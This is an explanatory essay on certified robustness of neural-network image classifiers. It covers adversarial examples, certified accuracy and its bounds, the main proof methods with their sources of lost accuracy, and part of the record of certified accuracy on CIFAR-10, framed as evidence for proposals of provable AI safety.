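# What the scaling record of certified robustness implies for provable AI safety

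## What certified accuracy measures and why it matters to the debate on provable AI safety

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning research that tries to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same under every small change to its input. A classifier is a program, here a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers measure progress mainly by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which they can prove that no change below a stated size alters the answer. The measure matters outside the field because several proposals for making advanced AI safe also rest on mathematical proof. Certified robustness provides a numerical record of attempts to prove one simple property of trained neural networks.

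### Adversarial examples and the defences against them

The field grew out of a discovery that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation procedure to find the smallest change that would produce a different answer. They succeeded with every network they studied, and the changes were hardly visible. In one set of altered photographs, the network classified every image as "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise was much less effective. A network still recognised about half of a set of handwritten digits under noise heavy enough to make them barely readable, while crafted changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

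*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the large effect of tiny input changes to simple addition. Much of what a network does is multiply input values by weights and sum the results. If each of *n* input values shifts by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights have average size *m*, the sum rises by ε × *m* × *n*. A photograph has many thousands of values, so shifts too small to see can add up to a large one. The same reasoning led to a fast attack, which computes the gradient (how the network's error responds to each input value) and moves every value one small step in the direction that increases the error. One network misclassified 89.4% of the handwritten digits altered in this way. Training the same kind of network on such examples cut the figure to 17.9%.

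Researchers proposed many defences besides training on adversarial examples, and a good number of them failed under careful attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven worked by spoiling the gradient on which the standard attacks depend. The adversarial examples still existed but were harder to find. The researchers replaced the component that spoiled the gradient with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the randomness a defence had introduced, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Their attacks did not invalidate the claims that proponents of adversarial training had made.

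Better testing did not solve the problem. By 2020 nearly all papers proposing new defences tested them against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected, mostly with simpler attacks than those in the original papers. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole literature, but it does show that a failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Adversarial images still mislead newer, deployed systems that interpret pictures, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) calls visual robustness a largely unsolved problem.

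These episodes reflect an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe, in which an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Testing can't show this, because the next attack may be better than the last, but a proof can if it covers every permitted change. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) therefore defend certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* as a way out of what they call the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders.

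### Norm balls and the accuracy figures

A proof needs an exact definition of a small change. The usual choice is a norm ball, which contains all inputs within a stated distance, the radius ε, of a given input. The distance is measured with an ℓp norm, in most papers ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. If an attacker changes one colour value by 3 levels and another by 4, the ℓ2 distance is 5 and the ℓ∞ distance is 4.

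A classifier *F* is locally robust at an input *x* if it gives the same answer throughout the ball:

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \implies F(x') = F(x)$$

The condition requires the label to stay the same throughout the ball, but the label need not be correct. A network that labels an image of a cat as a dog, and does the same for every other image in the ball around it, is locally robust at that image.

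The ball stands in for changes that a person would not notice. Mangal and colleagues defend its use, but report that critics call it both too weak, because real attackers need not stay inside it, and too strong, because it lets the attacker adjust every input value at will.

With the ball fixed, there are several ways to score a network on a set of test inputs. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that it classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly everywhere in the ball. This is the quantity of interest, and for a large network nobody can compute it exactly in practice, so researchers approach it from two sides. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attacks tried. Certified accuracy counts only the correctly classified inputs for which someone has a proof. (Some authors write "verified"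 or "certified robust accuracy" for the same measure.)

The figures stand in a fixed order, the core of which Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, set out:

$$\text{certified} \le \text{true robust} \le \text{empirical robust} \le \text{clean}$$

The first inequality holds because a valid proof guarantees that the network is robust at the input it covers, so certified inputs are a subset of the truly robust ones. The second holds because no attack within the ball can succeed at a truly robust input, so every such input survives whatever attacks the testers try. Other inputs may also survive because the attacks missed an adversarial example that exists. The last inequality holds because the ball includes the unaltered input, so an input that the network already gets wrong cannot count as surviving.

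Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, the best attacks change the answer on 250 of those, and a certifier proves the network robust on 400. Clean accuracy is 80%, empirical robust accuracy is 55%, and certified accuracy is 40%. True robust accuracy lies between 40% and 55%. For each of the 150 correctly classified images that were neither successfully attacked nor certified, either the attacks missed an adversarial example or the network is robust and the certifier could not prove it.

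For a given network, a stronger attack can only lower the empirical estimate, and a stronger proof method can only raise the certified one. Taken alone, a low certified accuracy could therefore mean either that the network is fragile or that the method is too weak to prove its robustness. Much of the later argument about the scaling record depends on which explanation is correct.

Certified accuracy is also a statistic about a test set. Each proof behind it covers the ball around one test input, so a new input needs a new proof. Mangal and colleagues point out that a system can attempt this proof during use and abstain if it fails. Because the correct label is unknown during use, a successful proof establishes only that the answer is stable.

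### How small the certified radius is

A certified accuracy means little without its radius. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reported a certified accuracy of 35.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as red, green and blue values, each with a brightness level from 0 to 255. If the radius applies to colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, one level is 1/255 and the radius is a straight-line distance of 36 levels.

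An attacker who spends the whole allowance on one colour value of one pixel can move it by 36 of the 255 levels. An attacker who spreads it evenly has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values to cover, and can move each of them by only

$$\frac{36}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx \frac{36}{388} \approx 0.09 \text{ of a level.}$$

Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase that second change because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, 8-bit images discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. If the attacker has to deliver such a file at this size, values can change only by whole levels, and the squares of those changes can sum to at most 36², or 1,296. The attacker could change 1,296 values, under 1% of those in the image, by one level each, or 36 values by six levels each.

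For comparison, Szegedy and colleagues reported an average distortion of about 0.0065 for their "ostrich" photographs. If that figure uses the root-mean-square measure and the 0-to-1 scale defined elsewhere in their paper, it equals about 1.7 levels per value, some 18 times the evenly spread change that the certificate covers. This comparison is calculated from figures in two papers, neither of which makes it. The smallest change that would fool a particular network may be well below that average.

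*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) also reports ImageNet results at a larger ℓ2 radius of 1. On the same assumptions, a change of that size could move one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or every value by about two-thirds of a level.

Radii in different norms cannot be compared directly. Athalye and colleagues tested several defences at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, or about 8 levels. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so all 150,528 values may move by 8 levels at once. Such a change has an ℓ2 length of about 3,100 levels, roughly 86 times the 36-level ℓ2 radius given earlier. But moving a single value by 36 levels stays within the ℓ2 limit and breaks the ℓ∞ limit, so neither ball contains the other.

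### Soundness, completeness and chance

How far a certified accuracy figure can be trusted depends on the certifier, the procedure that searches for the proofs (called a verifier in the wider literature on program verification). A certifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. A program that returned "not proved" for every image would be sound, but it would give every network a certified accuracy of zero. Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve, and the difficulty is in proving a useful amount while remaining sound.

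A certifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property in its class. For example, a program could run the network on every 8-bit image within the radius of a photograph. It would either find an image that changes the network's answer, which is an adversarial example, or prove that the network is robust for 8-bit images within that radius. But there are too many images to check. At the radius of 36/255, there are more than 10^3,000, counting only those that differ from the original by one level in 1,296 places.

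Better complete methods avoid listing images one by one, but they can still take too long to run. Mangal and colleagues note that complete certification of neural networks is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known algorithm grows explosively in the worst cases, and that existing complete methods have trouble with networks of modern size. Results on large datasets therefore come from incomplete certifiers, which can fail to find a proof even when no adversarial example exists. This is one source of the gap in the invented case above.

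Certificates can also be either deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate is a proof with no sampling error. Many deterministic certificates for large networks use a bound on how much the network can magnify a change in its input. A probabilistic certificate is a statistical conclusion drawn from running the classifier on many randomly perturbed copies of the input, and its probability of being wrong is at most a small stated value. Hu and colleagues put the rate of false claims for the leading sampling method at around 0.1%. For probabilistic certificates, the ordering of the accuracy figures therefore holds only up to that error.

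How much a 0.1% chance of error matters depends on how many certificates are issued. Because sampling is slow, researchers typically evaluate such methods on 500 images, or 1% of the ImageNet validation set. If each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5. For a deployed system that issued a million certificates at the same error rate, the expected number would be up to a thousand. An attacker would still have to find an adversarial example to exploit a false certificate, but the certificate could not guarantee that none exists.

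### The question for provable AI safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should carry a quantitative safety guarantee. A verifier would produce this guarantee by checking the system, or its output, against a mathematical statement of acceptable effects and a mathematical model of the world. The guarantee might be a formal proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The paper lists neural network verification among the existing work relevant to its agenda.

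Few writers have fully worked out what the record of certified robustness implies for proposals to make AI provably safe. The record could count as a proof of concept, because people have proved a precisely stated property of large trained networks. It could also count as a warning, because the property is modest, the radius is small and the proofs fail for many inputs. Or it may be evidence about something else, such as the difficulty of one kind of proof about one kind of object, and a guaranteed-safe system might never need that kind of proof.

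## How robustness certificates are computed and where each method loses accuracy

A low certified accuracy can result from a fragile network or a weak proof, and telling which requires knowing how the proofs work. The four main methods are complete verification, bound propagation, Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing. Each loses some accuracy, and the losses have three possible causes.

The norm ball causes a loss if no classifier could avoid it. If two test images have different correct labels and lie less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and no classifier can be both correct and robust at both. The trained network causes a loss if an adversarial example exists, so that even a perfect certifier would have to reject the image. The method causes a loss if the network is robust but the proof fails, or if the method works only for a restricted kind of network that classifies less well.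 The papers behind the four methods report results in enough detail to sort their losses this way, though they do not do so themselves.

Most of these networks consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the results, and usually applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer produces a score for each class, called a logit, and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit. A certifier has to show that this logit stays the highest throughout the ball.

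### Complete verification by splitting cases

A complete verifier takes the network's weights, a region of inputs and a property the output should have. It returns either a proof that the property holds or an input that violates it, unless it runs out of time.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. A ReLU is active when its sum is positive and inactive when its sum is negative, and it is linear in either case. Fixing every ReLU as active or inactive makes the whole network linear, so standard linear programming can decide whether any input violates the property. But a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2^*n* such combinations, and a simple verifier may have to check them all.

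*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduces the work by postponing the splits. It starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some units and repairs them one by one. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Meanwhile, it narrows the range of values each unit can take, which often rules out one of the two cases. The researchers often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. The worst-case running time is still exponential (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021).

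Researchers tested Reluplex on 45 small networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10^90 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks in about 110 hours, using 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. It found violations of a different property in 35 networks, but the researchers report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. In another case, it found a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table the network was meant to replace.

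The time also depends on the size of the region. For one input to one network, Reluplex proved robustness within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 in 6 seconds. A radius of 0.025 took 221 seconds, and a radius of 0.1 took about four hours. A larger ball should take longer because it leaves more ReLUs that could fall into either case.

No better search is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Their proof turns a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which holds if at least one of three conditions is true, and the problem is to find true-or-false values that make every clause hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can compute whether a clause holds:

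$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

The value of *y* is 1 if any *q* is 1, because the maximum is then 0, and *y* is 0 if all three are 0. A final unit adds up the *y* values, so with *n* clauses its output reaches *n* only if every clause holds. Further units force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A fast verifier that worked on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

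The hardness result applies to ReLU networks as a class, so every complete method faces it. But the proof uses artificial networks, so some trained networks may be easier to verify. Salman, Yang and colleagues (*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, 2019) ran a complete verifier on networks that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With a one-hour time limit, the verifier settled every case for networks whose training had made them easy to prove robust. It ran out of time on some images for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, some of which had only 200 hidden units.

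A complete method loses accuracy only on images where it times out. If the network is in fact robust at such an image, the loss is due to the method. The proofs are also only as exact as the computer's arithmetic. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which involves rounding, and its developers left exact arithmetic and independently checkable proofs to future work.

### Bound propagation

Because complete verification is slow, many certifiers instead compute bounds guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for inputs in the ball. These are lower and upper bounds on each logit, or on the gap between two logits. The network is robust on the ball if the correct class has the highest logit even in the worst case the bounds allow. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may include outputs that the network never produces.

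Interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation, is the simplest version. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input value and works out the corresponding limits for each unit, layer by layer, at roughly the cost of two ordinary runs of the network. Suppose that *x* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and that a network calculates *y* = *x* − *x*. The answer is always 0. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest possible value from the smallest, and the smallest from the largest:

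$$[0.9 - 1.1,\; 1.1 - 0.9] = [-0.2,\; 0.2]$$

The calculation allows two occurrences of the same *x* to take different values, such as 0.9 and 1.1. This happens in a network whenever a later unit combines several units that depend on the same inputs, which is nearly always the case.

Linear bound propagation avoids this particular error. For each unit, it stores a lower and an upper bound, each written as a linear function of the previous layer's values. It then substitutes these bounds backwards, layer by layer, until they depend only on the network's input. In the example, *x* and −*x* cancel, and the answer is exactly 0.

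The error returns at each ReLU whose sum *z* can be either negative or positive. If *z* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, the tightest convex region around the ReLU's graph is a triangle:

$$\max(0, z) \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

Now let *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let the network calculate ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) with two separate units. The true answer is 0 again. The triangle's upper edge is (*x* + 1)/2, so at *x* = 0 each unit may take any value from 0 to 0.5, and the bounds on the difference are [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. The linear bounds are half as wide but still loose, because they let the two ReLU outputs vary independently within the triangle.

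Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of certifiers, including interval and linear bound propagation, can do no better than a method that uses the triangle relaxation for every undecided ReLU and solves the resulting linear programs exactly. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Calculating it for a range of networks took more than 22 years of processor time.

The table shows some of their MNIST results, converted from error rates to accuracies. All four rows describe networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The upper estimate of robust accuracy is the share of images on which the complete verifier found neither an error nor an adversarial example.

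| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Upper estimate of robust accuracy | Certified by complete verifier (one-hour limit) | Certified by optimal relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 97.95% | 79.57% | 51.33% | 34.30% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 96.67% | 83.75% | 65.63% | 38.41% |
| On provable bounds | 0.1 | 95.91% | 85.55% | 85.55% | 82.76% |
| On provable bounds | 0.3 | 60.78% | 40.15% | 40.15% | 39.83% |

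For the adversarially trained network, certified accuracy under the optimal relaxation is about 58 points below clean accuracy. About 13 of those points are real fragility, since the complete verifier found adversarial examples. At least 27 come from the relaxation, because the verifier proved the same network robust on those images. The remaining 18 or so are undecided because the verifier timed out. For the network trained on provable bounds at the same radius, real fragility accounts for about 10 points and the relaxation for fewer than 3.

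Salman and colleagues also measured the largest radius they could certify around ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, attacks on the networks with ordinary or adversarial training first succeeded at radii 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified ones. The true radius lies between the certified radius and the one where attacks first succeeded, so the proofs may have missed most of it or, in some cases, only a little.

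The barrier applies only to methods that relax each ReLU layer separately. Salman and colleagues list several ways around it, such as treating a layer's units together or splitting some ReLUs into cases. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter relaxation that still handles one unit at a time. A fast certifier based on it proved more than the best possible certifier subject to the barrier. The lost accuracy therefore comes from the relaxation method, though the ways around the barrier generally require more computation.

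Interval arithmetic has stricter limits. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) considered points spaced two units apart on a line, with labels that alternate between two classes. For any radius α up to 1, they proved that no ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 such points in a way that interval arithmetic can prove robust at that radius. At a radius of 0.5, nine points are too many, however many units the layer has. A network with one hidden layer that is robust on these points always exists, so the limit comes from interval arithmetic itself.

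Mirman and colleagues' more general theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth and shape. Every network that classifies just three points on a line has some true robustness property that intervals cannot prove. They offer this as an explanation for the slow progress of certified training, but it may explain only part of it. The theorem requires proofs for every ball inside each class's region, including balls arbitrarily close to the neighbouring class, and it does not bound how many true properties intervals fail to prove for a given network. The same paper cites a contrasting earlier result, that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate other functions well.

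### Training a network on its own bounds

The table shows how much better a certifier performs on a network trained for it. Ordinary training reduces the error on the training images, whereas certified training reduces the worst-case error that the bounds allow, so the network learns weights for which the bounds stay tight. This also steers training away from some networks with good clean accuracy, because their bounds are loose.

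Surprisingly, training with looser bounds can produce networks with higher certified accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bounds and measured certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Interval arithmetic, the loosest, gave 86.8%, while the four tighter kinds gave between 69.8% and 83.7%.

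Jovanović and colleagues proved that with a perfect training procedure, a strictly tighter bound would do at least as well as a looser one, so the paradox does not come from a limit on what tight bounds could achieve. In practice, training adjusts the weights in small steps guided by the gradient. Some tight bounds jump when a weight changes slightly, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. Others respond to the weights in a strongly non-linear way, so even a small step may not have the effect expected from the gradient. Interval bounds have neither problem. The researchers tried to fix the tighter bounds, but improving one property often made another worse.

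This loss also comes from the method, although a perfect certifier would not reveal it. If training on some bound produces a fragile or inaccurate network, every verifier will correctly report it as such. In the last row of the table, for example, training on provable bounds at a radius of 0.3 left a clean accuracy of only 60.78%. The interval-trained network of Jovanović and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 86.8% at that radius on the same kind of images. The architectures differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, but it does show that the radius alone did not force the loss. The ball can account for at most the 13.2% of images that the interval-trained network failed to certify.

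### Lipschitz networks

Bound propagation has to repeat its calculation around every image. A Lipschitz network instead relies on one number for the whole network, its Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how far the logits can move when the input moves:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

The certifier takes the logits for an image and an upper bound on *L*, and it returns a radius. Let *M* be the gap between the two highest logits. The most efficient way for an attacker to close the gap is to lower the highest logit and raise the runner-up by the same amount *t*. The gap then shrinks by 2*t*, while the logits as a whole move a straight-line distance of √2 × *t*. A change of length *r* in the input moves the logits by at most *L* × *r*, so it can shrink the gap by at most √2 × *L* × *r*. The answer is therefore safe within the radius that Chiron and colleagues use:

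$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

For *L* = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the ℓ2 radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. To certify an image at a radius of 36/255, the same network needs a gap of about 0.2. The calculation takes one ordinary run of the network and no sampling.

A good value for *L* is hard to find. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that calculating the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. This is a valid upper bound, because a layer can magnify a change by no more than its own constant, but it may be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged, so the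 true constant is 1.

Such errors multiply with depth. If the bound is too high by a factor of 1.5 in each of ten layers, the total error is

$$1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

and the radius of 0.35 shrinks to about 0.006. The network itself is no more fragile than before. The whole reduction comes from the method, and a better bound on the same network would recover it. One better bound relies on semidefinite programming, a more powerful relative of linear programming, and takes the interaction between layers into account. But the cost of the version that ul Abdeen and colleagues describe rises with the cube of the number of units, so that twice as many units take about eight times as long. They propose approximations to reduce it.

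Most work on Lipschitz networks changes the network so that the simple product becomes accurate. An orthogonal layer multiplies its input by a matrix that rotates or reflects it, which preserves every distance, so the layer's constant is exactly 1. A series of orthogonal layers also preserves every distance, so the product and the true constant are both 1, and the mismatch between horizontal and vertical stretching in the example cannot arise. The functions between the layers can still shrink distances, so some designs replace ReLUs with functions that shrink them less.

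Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, need similar treatment. If the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the fast bound for the sum is 2, and ten such blocks in sequence give a bound of 1,024. Hu and colleagues found that the fast bounds were loose for conventional residual networks, and made the block linear to tighten them.

Orthogonality makes training take more computation, since ordinary training steps would destroy it. It also restricts what a layer can express, because a layer that preserves all distances cannot amplify a faint but informative feature or suppress an irrelevant one. The restriction is severe for convolutions, which image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues proved that a standard convolution on a single channel (one grid of values, such as the red values of an image) preserves all distances only if it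 has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The proof assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. Such a convolution can only shift the image and, if the weight is −1, reverse the sign of its values. It cannot average neighbouring pixels or detect an edge, so the network has to combine information across channels instead.

In practice, these networks lose accuracy because the function is built out of restricted layers and because of how it is trained, not because *L* must equal 1. Multiplying all logits by 10 multiplies both the gap and the constant by 10, which leaves the radius the same. Moreover, for any classifier with two classes, the distance to the boundary between them, taken as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that gives the same answers. The radius it certifies is exactly the true one, so in principle a Lipschitz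 certificate need not lose anything.

Chiron and colleagues describe a training problem in which a network that can change its logits only slowly has to spread its confidence over several classes where the boundary between them is narrow. In one of their experiments, a network with its Lipschitz constant fixed at 1 was much less accurate than one with a constant of 32. Other researchers compensate by rescaling the logits in the training objective, which lets training trade accuracy against robustness. It is not known how much of the remaining trade-off a better design could remove.

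The constant also covers the whole space of possible inputs, including regions that contain no images. If a network is steep in one of those regions, the certified radius shrinks everywhere. Bound propagation is less affected because it covers only the ball around the image being certified.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with networks of any architecture and size because it only runs the network, whereas the other methods examine its internals. Jovanović and colleagues describe it as more scalable than bound propagation, but with a probabilistic guarantee and extra computation each time the classifier is used.

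The method builds a smoothed classifier from an ordinary one. Given an image, the certifier makes many copies, adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and runs the original classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the class predicted most often. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original may be as fragile as before.

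Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the standard radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose the original classifier labels an image "cat" with probability *p*, above one half, when noise is added. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance *r*, every noisy copy shifts with it. The radius depends on how far this shift can lower the probability of "cat".

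The certifier knows *p* but not which noisy images the classifier labels "cat", so it has to assume the worst arrangement. Points that lie in the direction of the shift become more likely after it, and points on the opposite side become less likely. The attacker is best off if the "cat" images are those that lose the most probability, which means all images on the far side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. To contain a probability of *p* before the shift, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the original image, where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the shift, the boundary is closer to the centre of the cloud by *r*, and the probability of "cat" is

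$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

"Cat" keeps a majority as long as this exceeds one half, which is true when

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8, the radius is about 0.42. With *p* = 0.99 it is about 1.16.

Given only *p*, the formula for Gaussian noise cannot be improved, because the worst arrangement is possible. But a trained network's "cat" region probably does not have a flat boundary placed in the worst direction, and in that case the smoothed classifier is more robust than its certificate. The certificate misses this extra robustness because it is computed only from the votes.

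Sampling causes a further loss. Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the certifier uses a lower limit that is correct with high probability. Suppose that it draws 100,000 noisy copies, that all of them produce the same answer, and that the permitted chance of error is 0.1%. The lower limit is the value of *p* at which such a unanimous result would have a probability of only 0.001:

$$p^{100{,}000} = 0.001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.99993, \quad \Phi^{-1}(p) \approx 3.8$$

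The radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a perfectly stable classifier. More samples raise this cap slowly. Reaching 5σ at the same error rate would require about 24 million copies of each image, all classified the same way.

A larger σ also raises the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise. On colour values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1 requires σ to be at least 0.26 even if every vote agrees. This adds noise to each value with a standard deviation of about 67 brightness levels out of 255. If only 90% of the votes agree, σ has to be about 0.78, or 199 levels. The method also loses clean accuracy because the smoothed classifier gives wrong answers when the noise hides what the image shows.

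The formula concerns ℓ2 balls. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains changes of length ε√*d*, where *d* is the number of input values, so a Gaussian certificate covers an ℓ∞ radius of only

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For an ImageNet photograph, certifying the ℓ∞ radius of 8 levels discussed earlier requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12 on the 0-to-1 scale. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the noise would need a standard deviation more than three times the full range from black to white to reach that radius, and hardly anything of the image would remain.

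Three papers from 2020 examined whether a different kind of noise could solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that certifies an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every classifier must have a typical size that grows in proportion to ε√*d* on almost all pixels. Kumar, Levine and colleagues showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius falls in proportion to 1/√*d* for a broad class of noise distributions. Yang, Duan and colleagues reached a similar limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* for every method that uses only the label probabilities under noise.

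These limits apply to ℓ∞ balls and, more weakly, to balls in other ℓp norms with p > 2. They come from the ball's shape together with a method that only counts votes, so they do not mean that ℓ∞ robustness is impossible for large images. A certifier that also used information about the network's internal structure would not be subject to these limits, but it would face the difficulties of the other methods.

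### Sorting the losses

The table assigns each loss to a cause and names what would reduce it.

| Loss | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Images with different correct labels have overlapping balls | Norm ball | A smaller radius |
| Adversarial examples exist within the ball | Trained network | Different training or architecture |
| Complete verifier runs out of time | Method if the network is robust at that image, trained network if an adversarial example exists | More time, or networks that are easier to verify |
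| Interval or linear bounds are too wide | Method | Case-splitting, joint treatment of units, training on the bounds |
| Tighter bounds train worse networks | Method | Bounds that suit gradient-based training |
| Product of layer constants is too high | Method | Orthogonal layers or semidefinite bounds |
| Orthogonal layers limit what the network can express | Method | Less restrictive layers with accurate bounds |
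| Noise hides details of the image | Method | Less noise, at the cost of a smaller radius |
| Certified radius stops at about 3.8σ | Method | More samples |
| Smoothing's ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√*d* | Method and norm ball together | A certifier that uses more than the votes |

The norm ball itself probably explains very little of the lost accuracy at the radii in common use. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the balls around two ImageNet photographs with different labels would overlap only if the photographs were within 72 pixel levels of each other. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that is less than a fifth of a level per value, so the photographs would look identical. Apart from near-duplicates with conflicting labels, a classifier that is both correct and robust on all the test images should therefore exist. A practical training procedure may not be able to find it from the available data,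 but that would be a limitation of trained networks rather than of the ball.

Errors due to the trained network are harder to separate from errors due to the method. Certified training and orthogonal layers remove much of the slack in the proofs by changing the network, which may then make more mistakes on unaltered images. Complete verification would count those mistakes as the network's, even though they result from making its robustness easier to prove. A small gap between certified and empirical robust accuracy therefore shows that the proofs are tight for that network. Measuring the accuracy lost to the method also requires comparing the network's clean and robust accuracy with those of networks not designed to be provable.

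## The record of certified accuracy from 2018 to 2026

Most of the record comes from two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger images. Two certified accuracies are comparable only if they share a norm, a radius and a type of certificate, so each series below keeps all three fixed.

### CIFAR-10

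The harder of the two usual CIFAR-10 tests lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 out of 255 (an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255). Researchers have published certified accuracies for it since 2018. These three results are all deterministic.

| Year | Method | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | None | 46.0% | 33.1% |
| 2022 | SortNet | None | 54.8% | 40.4% |
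| 2024 | SortNet, retrained | 10 million | 54.8% | 41.8% |

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which trains a ReLU network on a mixture of interval and linear bounds. SortNet is a Lipschitz network for the ℓ∞ norm, so no layer can increase the largest change to any one value. The last row comes from *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), which trained SortNet with extra images made by an image generator.

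Certified accuracy rose by about 7 points in the first three years and by 1.4 points in the next two. In June 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* still described SortNet as performing particularly well at this radius but as less competitive at smaller radii.

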